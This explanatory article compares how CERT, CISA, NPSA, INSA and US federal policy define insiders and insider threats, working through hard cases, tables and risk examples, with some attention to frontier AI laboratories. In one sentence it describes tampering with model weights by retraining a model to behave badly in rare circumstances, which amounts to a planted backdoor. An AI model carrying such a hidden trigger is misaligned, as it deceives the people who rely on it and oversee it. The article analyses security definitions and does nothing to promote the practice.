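# Insider threats: how security bodies define and classify them, and where the categories fail at frontier AI laboratories

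## What the definitions are for and who wrote them

An insider threat is, roughly, the danger that someone an organisation has trusted with access will harm it, on purpose or by mistake. The term covers an administrator who wipes a server before leaving the job and, in most schemes, an employee who emails a file to the wrong address. Security bodies disagree about who is an insider, whether intent matters, whose harm counts, and whether to include an outsider with a stolen password. The concept developed around employees with badges and security clearances. Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same danger from their staff. They also face a less familiar one from AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with their own tools and permissions.

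Whether an act counts as an insider incident can depend on which definition is used. The acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception from CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) treats the episode as a typical example of everyday, non-malicious insider risk. The general definition in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* supports that reading if the upload exposed anything, because it includes unintentional acts that damage the confidentiality of an organisation's data and does not require anyone to have broken a rule. The definition in INSA (2015), from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US association of government and industry members,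 requires an act short of outright destruction to violate law or policy. The upload would not meet that definition, assuming the department's exception covered those documents.

The label matters because organisations act on it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026) set out in a letter to industry that US defence contractors must run a programme that gathers, combines and reports insider threat indicators. Contractors and their cleared employees must also report adverse information that could affect an employee's eligibility for classified access. A wider definition therefore puts more people and kinds of behaviour under watch, and can lead to someone losing their clearance.

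It also affects what happens to a person once the programme has noticed them. According to a fact sheet from the National Insider Threat Task Force, which sets standards for US government programmes, a programme may refer a worrying pattern to the FBI or an agency's inspector general, or it may find that the person has no malicious intent and needs help or further training. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020) presents a model in which personal predispositions, stress and concerning behaviour lead towards a harmful act, and a bad response by the employer, such as summary dismissal, is one of the steps on the way. On this model, an employer who treats a careless employee as malicious may help to make them so.

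Inconsistent definitions also make losses from insiders harder to measure. Reporting on a June 2007 workshop, Pfleeger noted the conventional claim that insiders cause about a third of computer security losses and added that nobody could confirm or refute it. The data were meager, partly because the people who collected them meant different things by "insider".

### The three parts of a scheme

A full scheme defines the insider, defines the threat and lists types. CISA puts these three parts under separate headings on one page. INSA and Theis, who was chief engineer at the insider threat centre of CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, each defined the insider and the threat in a single sentence. In both, the insider appears only in a clause about people who have or had authorised access.

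Keeping the parts separate is useful because they do not always agree, even within one scheme. CISA defines an insider as a person, but its list of threat types includes "indirect" third-party threats, which it describes as "generally flaws in systems" that expose resources to others. An incident can therefore match one of CISA's types without involving anyone who meets its definition of an insider. The same page also defines the threat twice, once in general terms for outside organisations to adopt and once to cover only harm to the Department of Homeland Security.

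Lists of types also differ in what they sort by. CISA sorts mainly by intent: negligent and accidental insiders on one side, intentional ones on the other, with collusion and third parties added under "other". CERT's main headings, as Theis gave them, go by what the insider did: sabotage of IT systems, theft of intellectual property, fraud, national security espionage and a miscellaneous group. Unintentional cases get four headings of their own:

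- accidental disclosure, such as a document sent to the wrong person
- malicious code that an outsider gets in through phishing or a planted device
- lost or badly discarded paper records
- lost or stolen portable equipment

CISA classifies an engineer who takes source code to a new employer as an intentional insider, while CERT classifies the same engineer as an intellectual property thief. Both labels are right, but a company that has recorded only intent for ten years cannot work out how many of its cases were theft and how many were sabotage.

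### The basic terms

An asset is anything whose loss or damage would hurt the organisation. Theis lists people, information, technology and facilities as assets. Security specialists divide harm to information and systems into three kinds: loss of confidentiality, when someone sees information they have no right to see; loss of integrity, when someone changes data or a system without permission; and loss of availability, when the people who need a system cannot use it.

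Authorised access is permission to use a system, a place or a piece of information, granted by someone entitled to grant it. A credential, such as a password, cryptographic key, badge or logged-in session, is used to demonstrate that permission. A thief with a working password has a credential but no authorised access, and the login page accepts the password just as it would from an employee. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-management firm SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone acts through legitimate credentials, it is extremely hard to tell malice from an honest mistake or a compromised account. All three leave much the same trace in the logs, so investigators often have to classify an incident before they know who acted or with what intent.

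Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the laboratory's consent, and the laboratory may not notice because it still has its own copy. Copying the weights breaches confidentiality. Tampering with them, for instance by retraining the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, breaches integrity, and deleting them causes a loss of availability.

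"Threat" and "risk" also mean different things, though vendors often use them interchangeably. Theis describes risk as the impact and likelihood associated with a threat. Two laboratories face the same threat if two hundred people can copy the weights at one and five can at the other, but the risk is higher at the first, other things being equal.

### The bodies and their audiences

CERT is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon funded by the US Department of Defense. It began work on insiders in 2001 with the US Secret Service, and it writes for any organisation that wants to prevent, detect or respond to insider incidents. Its authority rests on a collection of past cases. Theis found from these cases that behavioural warning signs were available before technical ones, which is the main argument for watching conduct as well as computers. The finding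 deserves some caution because, although a collection of incidents can show that people who did harm had often been in debt, late for work or about to resign, it can't show how many harmless colleagues were in the same position. An employer needs to know that number before acting on such signs.

The National Insider Threat Task Force has a narrower job. President Obama created it by Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after WikiLeaks released thousands of classified documents, and a national policy with minimum standards followed in November 2012. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence chair it jointly, and its work covers more than 80 federal departments and agencies that handle classified material. Its definition reflects this origin. It concerns threats to national security from people with access to US government resources, and excludes a private company's losses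 unless they are also losses to the government.

The task force's status is unclear, but it probably still exists with fewer resources than before. A July 2026 copy of *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*, a page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), carries a notice that the website is an archive and no longer receives updates. The notice does not mention the task force closing, and in January ODNI's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) Mission* still listed training for 2026. The notice may only reflect a change of website, since ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026) came out at a different web address in March. According to its fact sheet, the task force lasts until the President decides that its work is over. Its resources are more in doubt. Officials told Government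 Executive (2025) that they expected severe budget cuts at the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which runs the task force day to day with the FBI, and that the centre had already shrunk from five directors to one.

CISA focuses on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and water systems. In January it issued advice on insider threats for infrastructure operators and for state, local, tribal and territorial governments (Edwards, *CISA Issues New Guidance to Address Insider Threats*, 2026). Its main text is the Insider Threat Mitigation Guide, first issued in 2020 and revised on 9 September 2026. CISA considers the guide usable by any organisation, regardless of how mature its security is (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*, 2026). The guide's broad categories are malicious conduct, negligence and unintentional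 actions (Security Today, *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance*, 2026). The revision added material on remote work, visitor screening, hostile departures and people's use of AI to manipulate or deceive. It does not cover AI agents as possible insiders, which SecureWorld considered its most important gap.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic security service MI5, advises businesses, universities and infrastructure operators on physical and personnel security. It replaced the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure in 2023. NPSA uses "insider threat" to mean the insider, or group of insiders, likely to cause harm, whereas the American bodies CERT and CISA use it to mean the potential for harm, and this difference causes confusion.

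INSA wrote its definition because its members were dissatisfied with the existing ones. In November 2015 its insider threat subcommittee, which drew on government and industry, observed that most of the many existing definitions left out some aspect of the problem. Several industries had also complained that the existing wordings made it harder to run a programme. The directors of the Defense Security Service (DCSA's predecessor) and of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center endorsed INSA's definition, in particular its language on workplace violence. Their endorsements give the text more official weight than a trade association's usually has, but do not oblige anyone to use it.

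Companies and vendors also have their own schemes. Intel wrote *A Field Guide to Insider Threat* (2015) because it could not protect against every scenario and wanted standard terms so that it could rank the most likely and most damaging ones. Vendors write their annual surveys with customers in mind, and their categories tend to be broad. Gurucul (2026), which sells insider risk software, reported on a survey of more than 700 IT and security professionals. Of their organisations, 74% ranked negligent insiders as a top concern, 65% compromised accounts and 59% malicious insiders (the figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents must have been able to pick several). CISA's list of types has no separate heading for compromised accounts. In the same survey, 45% of organisations said they already classed AI copilots and generative AI tools as insider risk.

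The headline numbers in this literature need care for the same reason. Gurucul found that 90% of organisations had had at least one insider incident in the previous 12 months, while industry research cited by SecureWorld found that 77% had suffered insider-related data loss over 18 months, a lower figure for a longer period. "Incident" is a wider term than "data loss", and the two surveys presumably asked different people, but the published percentages don't show how much of the gap each difference explains. Cost estimates also depend on the definition used. *Save the Date* (2026), an announcement for an insider risk conference, quotes an industry estimate that insider incidents cost organisations an average of $19.5 million in 2025, largely because of negligent, non-malicious behaviour. A definition limited to malicious insiders would exclude much of that sum.

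None of these bodies wrote mainly for frontier AI laboratories, and few of their rules bind one. The executive order applies to federal agencies with classified information. DCSA's requirements apply to contractors with security clearances, so a laboratory would be subject to them only for its cleared work. CISA and NPSA offer only advice. A laboratory can therefore largely choose its own definition, and so how many of its staff to monitor and which incidents to report as insider cases.

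### Forty-two definitions

Researchers complained about inconsistent definitions of insider threat well before AI laboratories had reason to care. Bishop and Gates (2008), in *Defining the Insider Threat*, pointed out that the Secret Service, RAND, CERT, universities and the financial sector had all studied the problem without settling on a consistent definition. Mundie, Perl and Huth (2013), all of CERT, examined 42 definitions of "insider" and "insider threat" in *Toward an Ontology for Insider Threat Research*. They wanted to understand the concepts researchers were using and help them communicate, as a step towards an ontology, a formal account of a field's concepts and the relations between them. Their follow-up, *Insider Threat Defined* (2014), looked for the prototypical case of an insider threat. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) still offered a new taxonomy to help disambiguate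 insider incidents and the defences against them.

A count of 42 somewhat overstates how independent the definitions are of one another. CISA's page refers readers to CERT's definition, Intel drew on CERT's research for its field guide, and INSA cites CERT's guide to mitigating insider threats in a later paper on categories. Agreement among these schemes may partly reflect this common source, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that several bodies reached the same answer independently. Their differences are more informative, since a body that had CERT's wording and changed it presumably had a reason. For example, CISA counts people who merely know an organisation well as insiders, while CERT's definition covers only people who have, or once had, authorised access.

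## Who counts as an insider

Every scheme starts from an insider's access to things that a stranger cannot reach. They differ on whether that access has to be current, and whether knowledge of the organisation or authority over its affairs can substitute for it.

### Access, present and past

The US government's definition covers only people who currently have access. The National Insider Threat Policy of November 2012, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, defines an insider as any person with authorised access to any US government resource, including personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks and systems. An intelligence analyst who retired last month is therefore no longer an insider, even if she remembers sensitive information.

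In other respects the definition is very wide. It covers a visitor with a day pass and, read literally, a taxpayer logged in to a government website. This probably does little harm, because the policy applies only to agencies and people with access to classified material. A company that borrowed the definition without that limit would have to count its customers as insiders.

CERT counts people whose access has ended as insiders. In *Case Studies of an Insider Framework*, Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2009) quote the 2005 definition from CERT and the Secret Service, which covered people who had, or once had, permission to use the information systems they eventually used to do harm. They object that it misses a disgruntled janitor, who can walk up to the machines but has no permission to use them. CERT's later wording, as Theis gave it, refers to an organisation's assets, which include its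 facilities, so it covers a janitor who is authorised to enter the building.

None of the definitions that include past access sets a time limit on it. A technician who spent one afternoon in 2015 repairing a printer is still an insider under the CERT, CISA and NPSA definitions. There are reasons to include former staff, who may still have files, passwords or friends who work there. But an employer that wants to list its insiders has to choose its own cut-off.

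NPSA has changed its definition the most. Until May 2023 it defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access to an organisation's assets for unauthorised purposes. That definition excluded employees who were honest or merely careless. Since then the term has covered anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of the organisation's resources, which include its people, processes, information, technology and facilities.

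NPSA gave several reasons for changing its definition. Its research indicated that people with legitimate access could cause harm directly through unintentional acts, and the old definition left such people out. A rapid review of the literature found that most definitions of an insider mention access but not exploitation or malice, and close partners such as CERT and the US government had recently made similar changes to their definitions. The old scheme also defined only one term, so it did not separate everyone with access from the few who become a threat, and people used the terminology interchangeably and often in the wrong context.

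The last of these reasons seems the strongest, because an employer has to vet and train people before any of them has done anything wrong, and needs a word for them that is not an accusation. The literature review is weaker support, since it shows what other bodies do, not that they are right. The change also makes NPSA's earlier findings hard to compare with anything counted under the new definition. The research behind its 2009 and 2013 insider data collection study used the old definition, so those findings describe people who exploited their access.

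### Knowledge without access

Both CISA and NPSA refer to "authorised access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources (CISA with American spelling), but it is unclear whether the knowledge must also be authorised. If so, the clause covers people whom the organisation has told something in confidence; otherwise, anyone well informed could be an insider. CISA's examples support the wider reading. One is a person who knows about the organisation's pricing, costs, strengths and weaknesses, with no requirement that they learned this from the organisation.

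For most people the clause makes no difference, because they gained their knowledge through access that had already made them insiders. It matters for someone who never had access, such as an engineer at a software supplier who designed a billing system that a hospital uses but never logged in to the hospital's copy. CERT's definition excludes her, while the wider reading of CISA's includes her.

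Hunker and Probst, quoted in *Insight into Insiders and IT*, define an insider threat as an individual with privileges who misuses them or whose access results in misuse. Their definition does not mention knowledge. There is a good case for leaving knowledge out, because it does not separate insiders from outsiders very well. A trade journalist or a competitor's analyst may know more about a company's prices and weak points than most of its staff do. The company can close an account, but it cannot withdraw knowledge or list everyone who has it. Neumann, whose view the same survey reports, does use knowledge to distinguish insiders from outsiders, and he accepts the odd consequence that an intruder remains an outsider until he has learned enough to be indistinguishable from the insider he is impersonating.

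Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2010), in *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"*, offer a way to keep the criterion by treating knowledge as a form of access. In their example, knowing that a user named "root" has the password "gleep" is useless unless one also knows which organisation has a server with that user and password. On this approach, knowledge counts when it enables someone to do something to a particular organisation. A former administrator who remembers a working password is an insider, and the journalist probably is not.

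This works less well for secrets whose disclosure alone does damage, such as the date of an unannounced merger. *Inside and Out?*, an article in the Journal of Information Warfare, covers them by defining an insider as anyone with skills, knowledge, resources or access that are considered privileged to an organisation or under its control. Knowledge of the merger date would qualify, unlike knowledge of a published price list. This seems to be the best version of the knowledge criterion, although it requires the organisation to decide in advance what it regards as privileged.

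### Authority over assets

*Countering Insider Threats* (2008) records that 31 researchers and practitioners, mostly from Europe and the United States, spent a week on the problem in July 2008 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Insight into Insiders and IT* reports that the seminar defined an insider as a person "legitimately empowered" with the right to access, represent or decide about one or more of an organisation's assets.

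This definition adds the words "represent" and "decide." A sales agent who can sign contracts in the company's name, or a board member who can vote to sell a subsidiary, can do great damage without logging in to anything. An access-based definition would usually count both, since both are likely to have a badge, but the danger they pose comes mostly from their authority to act for the company.

Not all the participants kept to the definition. Pfleeger and Frincke both attended, but each co-authored a 2010 paper that used a different one. Pfleeger's paper required legitimate access to an organisation's computers and networks, and Frincke's required current or past authorised access to its systems, data or network. Neither mentioned representing or deciding. The 2008 definition also omits knowledge, but the summary of a follow-up seminar, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Insider Threats* (2010), explains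 that insiders' knowledge of an organisation and its systems makes their malicious actions hard to tell from their harmless ones. Knowledge may therefore be more useful for explaining why insiders are difficult to catch than for deciding who is one.

Authority also affects who has to follow the rules. The 2012 policy's definition of "employee" includes contractors, subcontractors, consultants and members of the armed forces, but excludes the President and Vice President. Both still meet the policy's definition of an insider, which uses the phrase "any person". However, the accompanying standards require training and signed monitoring agreements for cleared employees, a term that also excludes the President and Vice President.

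Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2008), in *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us*, discuss a President who reads a classified memo on television because it supports the President's policy, and declassifies it only for that reading. This breaks the ideal rule that classified memos stay secret, but they consider prosecuting a President for it infeasible, so the rule that operates in practice permits the disclosure. A similar difficulty arises with anyone who can change the rules meant to bind them, including AI company executives.

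### Degrees of insiderness

All the definitions so far sort people into insiders and everyone else. Bishop proposed in 2005 that an insider is a trusted entity with the power to violate one or more rules of a security policy. "Entity" leaves room for software as well as people. Someone may be able to break one rule but not another, so insider status depends on the rule. Bishop and Gates therefore describe someone as an insider with respect to a particular resource. If the worry is that printed documents will leave the building, the janitor is an insider, while remote colleagues with far more computer privileges are not.

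Bishop and colleagues make this exact by describing access as pairs, each consisting of a resource and one way of using it. Writing to a printer is one pair, and carrying the printer out of the building is another. Each person has a set of these pairs. On the natural reading of the model, one person is more of an insider than another if her set contains every pair in his and at least one more.

Suppose that an AI laboratory cares about four pairs, and that three people have the following access:

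| | Read the model weights | Change the model weights | Read the training logs | Enter the server room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha, engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben, researcher | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla, technician | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Asha can do everything that Ben can, and she can also change the weights, so she is more of an insider than he is. Carla can enter the server room, unlike Asha and Ben, but she cannot read the weights, which they both can. Her set does not contain either of theirs, and neither of theirs contains hers, so she cannot be ranked against them. Asha has three pairs and Carla has two, but that does not make Asha more of an insider, because the model compares the sets' contents, not their sizes. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a partial order.

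An organisation can rank all its insiders by assigning a value to each combination of resources they can access. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a company that writes software for recording land ownership fears that somebody will secretly alter the code. On a scale from 0 to 100, it values access to both the backups and the servers at 75, the backups alone at 70, a developer's workstation and the servers at 60, and the servers alone at 50. Tom, a system administrator, therefore scores 75. Judy, the company's president, scores 70 because she can access the backups, and Kolya, a developer, scores 60. Judy ranks above Kolya only because of the values the company chose, since they have no access in common.

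The authors admit that this costing is unrealistic. It leaves out reputation, attacks that need several resources at once, and Judy's power to hire and fire the administrators. The Dagstuhl definition was written to include that kind of power.

The approach also covers people who are not employees. In the same example, Kolya's wife, Natalya, receives the same rating as he does because she can use his computer when he leaves it connected. The paper also describes a similar real case. Before an election in June 2006, some supervisors of poll workers in San Diego County took electronic voting machines home, in some cases for more than a week, and their families had effectively unrestricted access to them. Bishop and colleagues count the families as insiders. A definition that requires authorised access would exclude them, because nobody had authorised them to touch the machines.

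In 2010 Bishop and colleagues turned the idea into a formal definition. They compare an organisation's policy at several levels: what the organisation ideally wants, including the purpose of each action; what a computer could enforce; what the administrators have configured; and what users can actually do, given the system's flaws. An insider is anyone whose rights differ between two levels. For example, Mary is an insider if she is allowed to read patients' data only to compile statistics, but the computer cannot check her purpose and so also lets her read the data in order to sell it.

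The definition is precise but broad. A remote attacker who exploits a software flaw also counts as an insider, because he gains rights that the ideal policy denies him. Bishop and colleagues accept this because they want defenders to focus on who has what access more than on who is called an insider. That is sensible advice for deciding where to put controls, but the definition is less helpful in a law or contract that requires companies to report insider incidents, because most successful intrusions would qualify.

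### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to five people. For the 2012 policy, it assumes that the organisation is a US government agency.

| Definition | Dismissed employee whose account still works | Former developer who knows the system | Janitor | Vendor's technician | Worker hired under a false identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National policy, 2012 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
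| CERT and Secret Service, 2005 | Yes, if he uses it to do harm | Only if he does harm through systems he was once allowed to use | No | Only if allowed to use the systems and he harms through them | Arguable |
| CERT, later wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| CISA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NPSA, before May 2023 | No | No | Only if he exploits his access or means to | Only if he exploits his access or means to | Arguable |
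| NPSA, since May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Dagstuhl, 2008 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Bishop, 2005 | Yes | Only if he knows a way in | Yes, for what he can reach | Yes, for what he services | Yes |

The dismissed employee still has a working password but is no longer authorized to use it, so the 2012 policy excludes him just when he may have most reason to do harm. The Dagstuhl wording is unclear here because "has been empowered" could describe a right that has since ended. Bishop and colleagues illustrate their formal definition with almost the same case, that of Nancy, whom they call a classic insider. She leaves for a better job and the personnel department asks for her account to be closed, but the system administrator is ill that day.

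They point out that closing the account might not be enough either, because an employee could have set up a program that emails company data to a private address every evening. Verizon's *Insider Threat* describes a resentful employee who left behind "mass delete" commands set to run long after he left. When he planted the commands, he was an insider under all of these definitions, except possibly the 2005 wording if they never ran. Under the 2012 policy, he would no longer have been one when they took effect. An organisation that uses a present-tense definition should therefore classify an incident by the date of the act, not the date of the damage.

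CERT counts the former developer as an insider because he once had authorised access, and he would remain one even if he had forgotten everything. CISA has a second reason to include him, since its examples name people who develop an organisation's products and know their secrets. For Bishop, his status depends on whether he can still do anything, such as exploit a flaw that he remembers and nobody has repaired.

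A definition limited to computer users is too narrow. In another of Verizon's scenarios, a janitor's employer announces pay cuts, and shortly afterward an outsider offers him "bonus pay" to plug a USB drive into various systems. He can do this without an account because he can walk up to the machines. CISA's examples of insiders include custodians, vendors and repair staff.

A computer repair technician counts as an insider under nearly every definition while he is at work, but he is harder to classify before and after. Bishop and colleagues observe that people who repair a computer have unrestricted access to it, but only for limited periods. A scheme that labels the technician once, as either an insider or an outsider, does not record that time limit. It is more useful to know which machine he can open and for how long.

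A worker hired under a false identity is harder to classify. He applies with another person's name and papers, passes the interview and receives a laptop and an account. The employer gave permission to the man it interviewed, but it believed he was somebody else and might never have hired him under his own name. Definitions based on "authorised" or "legitimate" access do not specify which of these facts determines whether he is an insider. In the Dagstuhl wording, "legitimately" could refer to the employer's procedure, which was proper, or to the applicant's claim, which was not. According to *Insight into Insiders and IT*, Predd and colleagues deliberately left "legitimate" undefined in 2008 because its meaning depends on an organisation's own policies and values. An employer could therefore decide in advance whether such a worker counts as an insider.

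He counts as an insider under CISA's examples, which include anyone to whom the organisation has supplied a computer or network access. NPSA's current definition would probably cover him too, if not immediately, then once he has worked there long enough to know the organisation. Bishop and colleagues treat trust as relevant only because it leads to access, so the employer's mistake in trusting him does not matter. He is an extreme case under their formal definition because he should have had no access at all, whereas the ideal policy forbids only one use of Mary's access.

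On balance, it makes sense to count him as an insider. Unlike a masquerader, who gets in as another user, he has an account the employer created for him, and he gets to know the work and his colleagues as any recruit would. A stronger login check would not stop him, because the employer issued the login to him. Better identity checks at hiring might stop him, and tight limits on what new staff can access would reduce the damage. An employer that records him only as an outside attacker could easily overlook both measures.

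## What counts as an insider threat

Most insiders never harm their employer, so a definition of insider threat has to specify which harm would count. It can have up to five parts: who acts, what they do, their state of mind, what harm follows and who suffers it. Two bodies that agree on who is an insider may still disagree about whether an incident is an insider case, because they define the other four parts differently.

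### Six definitions compared

The national policy of 2012 defined the insider threat for the federal programmes that Executive Order 13587 had required. The order itself gave no definition. When the National Insider Threat Task Force later wrote for organisations more generally, it kept the policy's main elements but counted harm to the organisation itself. The table lists the two definitions on CISA's page separately, with the narrower one under the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CERT's current wording dates from 2017, and Theis used it in 2020.

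| Definition | Actor | Act | State of mind | Harm | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National policy, 2012 | Person with authorised access to a US government resource | Uses that access | Witting or unwitting | Damage to security, for example through espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure or loss of resources | The United States |
| Task force, later wording | Person with authorised access | Uses that access | Witting or unwitting | Harm in general | The organisation |
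| DHS | Insider with authorised access | Uses that access | Witting or unwitting | Harm to mission, resources, personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks or systems | The department |
| INSA, 2015 | Person who has or once had authorised access | Breaks a law or policy, or commits a destructive act | Witting or unwitting | Actual or possible loss or degradation of information, resources or capabilities; physical harm | Government or company; people in the workplace |
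| CERT, 2017 | Person who has or had authorised access to assets | Uses that access | Malicious or unintentional | Any negative effect, actual or possible | The organisation |
| CISA, general | Person who has or had authorised access or knowledge | Uses that access or an understanding of the organisation | Malicious, complacent or unintentional | Loss of integrity, confidentiality or availability | The organisation, its data, personnel or facilities |

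Whether an act counts as an insider threat can depend solely on whose harm the definition covers. If a clerk at a federal agency steals a few blank laptops from a storeroom and sells them, the theft would probably not qualify under the 2012 policy, which mentions the loss of departmental resources only as a way of damaging the United States. The same theft from DHS would count under the DHS definition, which names equipment among the things an insider might harm.

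Definitions that name the organisation as the victim have a different weakness, which is that they can understate harm to people outside it. If an engineer at a water company hides test results that show contamination, customers may fall ill months before the company pays a fine. CERT's definition covers the engineer because his conduct could hurt the company. Read strictly, though, it counts the fine and the lost reputation as the harm, and the illness only as their cause. INSA mentions physical harm to other people, but only "in the workplace", which leaves out customers at home. A company that ranks threats by the damage to itself could easily rank this one too low.

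The definitions also differ on whether an insider must use their access. An accountant who breaks into a colleague's locked office with a crowbar and smashes her computer has permission to be in the building but not in that room. Someone applying the 2012 policy's test to a company would have to decide whether access to the building is enough to meet it. The question doesn't arise under INSA's definition, which requires only that the person has or had access and then commits a destructive act. CISA's general definition would probably also cover him, since it includes people who use their understanding of an organisation, such as knowing which office to break into.

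CISA describes the harm in terms borrowed from information security that do not fit people well. An assault that leaves a nurse unable to work might reduce the nurse's "availability", but it is hard to say what the confidentiality of personnel would mean, unless it refers to their records. The DHS version is clearer here because it lists workplace violence.

### CERT's move away from intent

CERT's early studies with the Secret Service covered current and former employees and contractors who had intentionally exceeded or misused their access to networks, systems or data. They excluded mistakes, such as emailing a customer list to the wrong address, however costly. The Secret Service's involvement was probably part of the reason, since the agency investigates crimes and most of the crimes in question require intent.

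CERT first gave insiders' mistakes a separate name, "unintentional insider threat", and left its definition of malicious insider threat unchanged. It later combined the two. American Security Today's *New CERT ‘Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats’ Released* lists recognition of non-malicious insiders among the changes in a new edition of CERT's main guide. It also quotes a remark that the landscape had changed considerably since the previous edition, especially because of new directives for government bodies and their contractors. The remark concerns the edition as a whole, but it suggests that federal rules, which had covered unwitting harm since 2012, were part of the reason CERT included non-malicious insiders.

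The 2017 definition dropped the requirement of intent. It also replaced networks, systems and data with "assets", which for CERT include people and buildings, and replaced damage to information with anything that could negatively affect the organisation. These two replacements extend the definition to violence, because an employee who uses his badge to enter the building and attack a colleague has used his access to one asset to harm another. For this reason, CISA refers readers to the 2017 text, which it describes as an updated definition that includes "the potential for physical acts of harm".

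The new definition covers people who use their access "either maliciously or unintentionally", but some conduct is neither in the ordinary sense of the words. For example, a nurse who lends a colleague her password so that a patient gets treated sooner does so on purpose and means well. CERT's separate definition of unintentional threats covers any harm an insider causes without malicious intent. If "unintentionally" is read that way, it applies to the harm and not to the act, and the new definition includes the nurse.

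Although the definition of an insider threat now includes accidents, CERT's finding that behavioural warning signs tend to come before technical ones still relies heavily on cases where people planned what they did. Someone who mistypes an address may have shown no warning signs beforehand, so employers should be cautious about applying the finding to accidents.

### "Wittingly or unwittingly"

The national policy defines the threat as an insider using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States". DHS and the task force kept this wording. It is awkward because "to do harm" normally states a purpose, as in "he went back to the office to delete the files", and a person cannot have a purpose unwittingly.

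The purpose in the phrase could belong to someone other than the insider. For example, a foreign intelligence officer who intends harm might pose as a conference organiser and persuade an engineer with access to restricted slides to send them to him. This reading fits the policy's background in counterintelligence, and the standards issued with the policy require training on how adversaries recruit trusted insiders and collect classified information. But it excludes an engineer who accidentally leaves the same slides on a train, because nobody intends harm in that case.

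Alternatively, "to do harm" could describe a result, so that the definition applies whenever an insider uses their access and harm follows. This reading covers the slides on the train. It is probably what the drafters meant, because the policy's examples include the loss or degradation of resources, which often happens without anyone wanting it. CISA's page makes this explicit for DHS by listing "intentional or unintentional loss or degradation" among the behaviours the definition covers.

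This reading has no obvious limit. If a hospital administrator installs an approved update as instructed and it makes patients' records unavailable for a day, she has used her authorised access and unwittingly harmed the hospital. She has broken no rule and made no mistake, and few people would call her an insider threat, but a definition based only on access and results includes her.

INSA's definition deals with this better than the others. It covers an insider who "commits" harmful or potentially harmful acts, wittingly or unwittingly, so the puzzle about purpose does not arise. The acts must also contravene law or policy, which excludes the administrator. However, the other half of the definition, on "destructive acts, to include physical harm to others in the workplace", does not require breaking a rule. Read literally, it makes a forklift driver who accidentally reverses into a colleague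 an insider threat. The directors who endorsed INSA's text welcomed its language on workplace violence, so they presumably did not intend it to cover such accidents.

"Unwittingly" also leaves open what the insider doesn't know. An employee who deliberately forwards files to a personal account to finish work at the weekend may know that this is against the rules, but not that a thief is reading the account. None of the definitions that use the phrase specifies whether "unwittingly" refers to breaking the rule or to causing the harm.

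The federal programmes focus less on accidental harm than the definition suggests. President Obama's covering memorandum describes the danger as "insiders who misuse their access", and the policy calls for training on the risk from "malicious insiders". The minimum standards ask for monitoring, investigation and the reporting of suspicious behaviour. An agency could meet them fully and still do little to prevent accidents such as an employee leaving slides on a train.

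### Risk, threat and event

Along with its new definition of an insider, NPSA introduced three others in May 2023:

- insider risk: how likely an insider's action or inaction is to cause the organisation harm or loss, and how serious the impact would be
- insider threat: an insider or group of insiders who either intend to cause harm or loss or are likely to
- insider event: something an insider does, intentionally or not, that has resulted in harm or loss or could do so

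A hospital can illustrate all three. Forty of its staff can export the full patient database. The hospital estimates a 1 in 50 chance each year that one of them will cause a leak of the records, which would cost £5 million. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of £100,000 a year. This is one common way to express a risk, though NPSA does not prescribe a formula. The risk exists even if all forty are happy in their jobs.

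Daniel, one of the forty, learns that the hospital will not renew his contract and decides to sell the database to a marketing firm. He is now an insider threat under NPSA's definition, although he has not yet acted. That evening he copies the database to a portable drive, which is an insider event. It would still be one if a guard took the drive from him at the door, because the definition includes activity that could have led to harm. The hospital might then raise its estimate of the risk from the other thirty-nine, because it has learned how easy the database was to copy.

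Now suppose Ruth, who sits next to Daniel, saves the same database to a folder the whole hospital can open. This is also an insider event, but Ruth may not have been an insider threat beforehand. She intended no harm, so she met the definition only if she was already careless enough to be "likely" to cause some. A hospital would miss her if it looked only for threats and did not record events. NPSA does not say how likely harm has to be before a person becomes a threat, so each employer has to set its own threshold.

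NPSA applies the term "insider threat" to people, and the word "likely" in its definition allows that judgement even of someone who intends no harm and has done none. The American definitions avoid this by reserving the term for the potential for harm, but the US government does not always follow them. The 2012 standards define the threat as something an insider might do, yet list among their aims deterring employees "from becoming insider threats".

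NPSA's definitions are slightly inconsistent. Insider risk includes inaction, such as a guard's failure to lock a door, but an insider event is defined as an "activity". The guard's failure should presumably count as both, and an organisation that adopts the definitions could avoid argument by adding "or failure to act" to the definition of an event.

### Lawful whistleblowing

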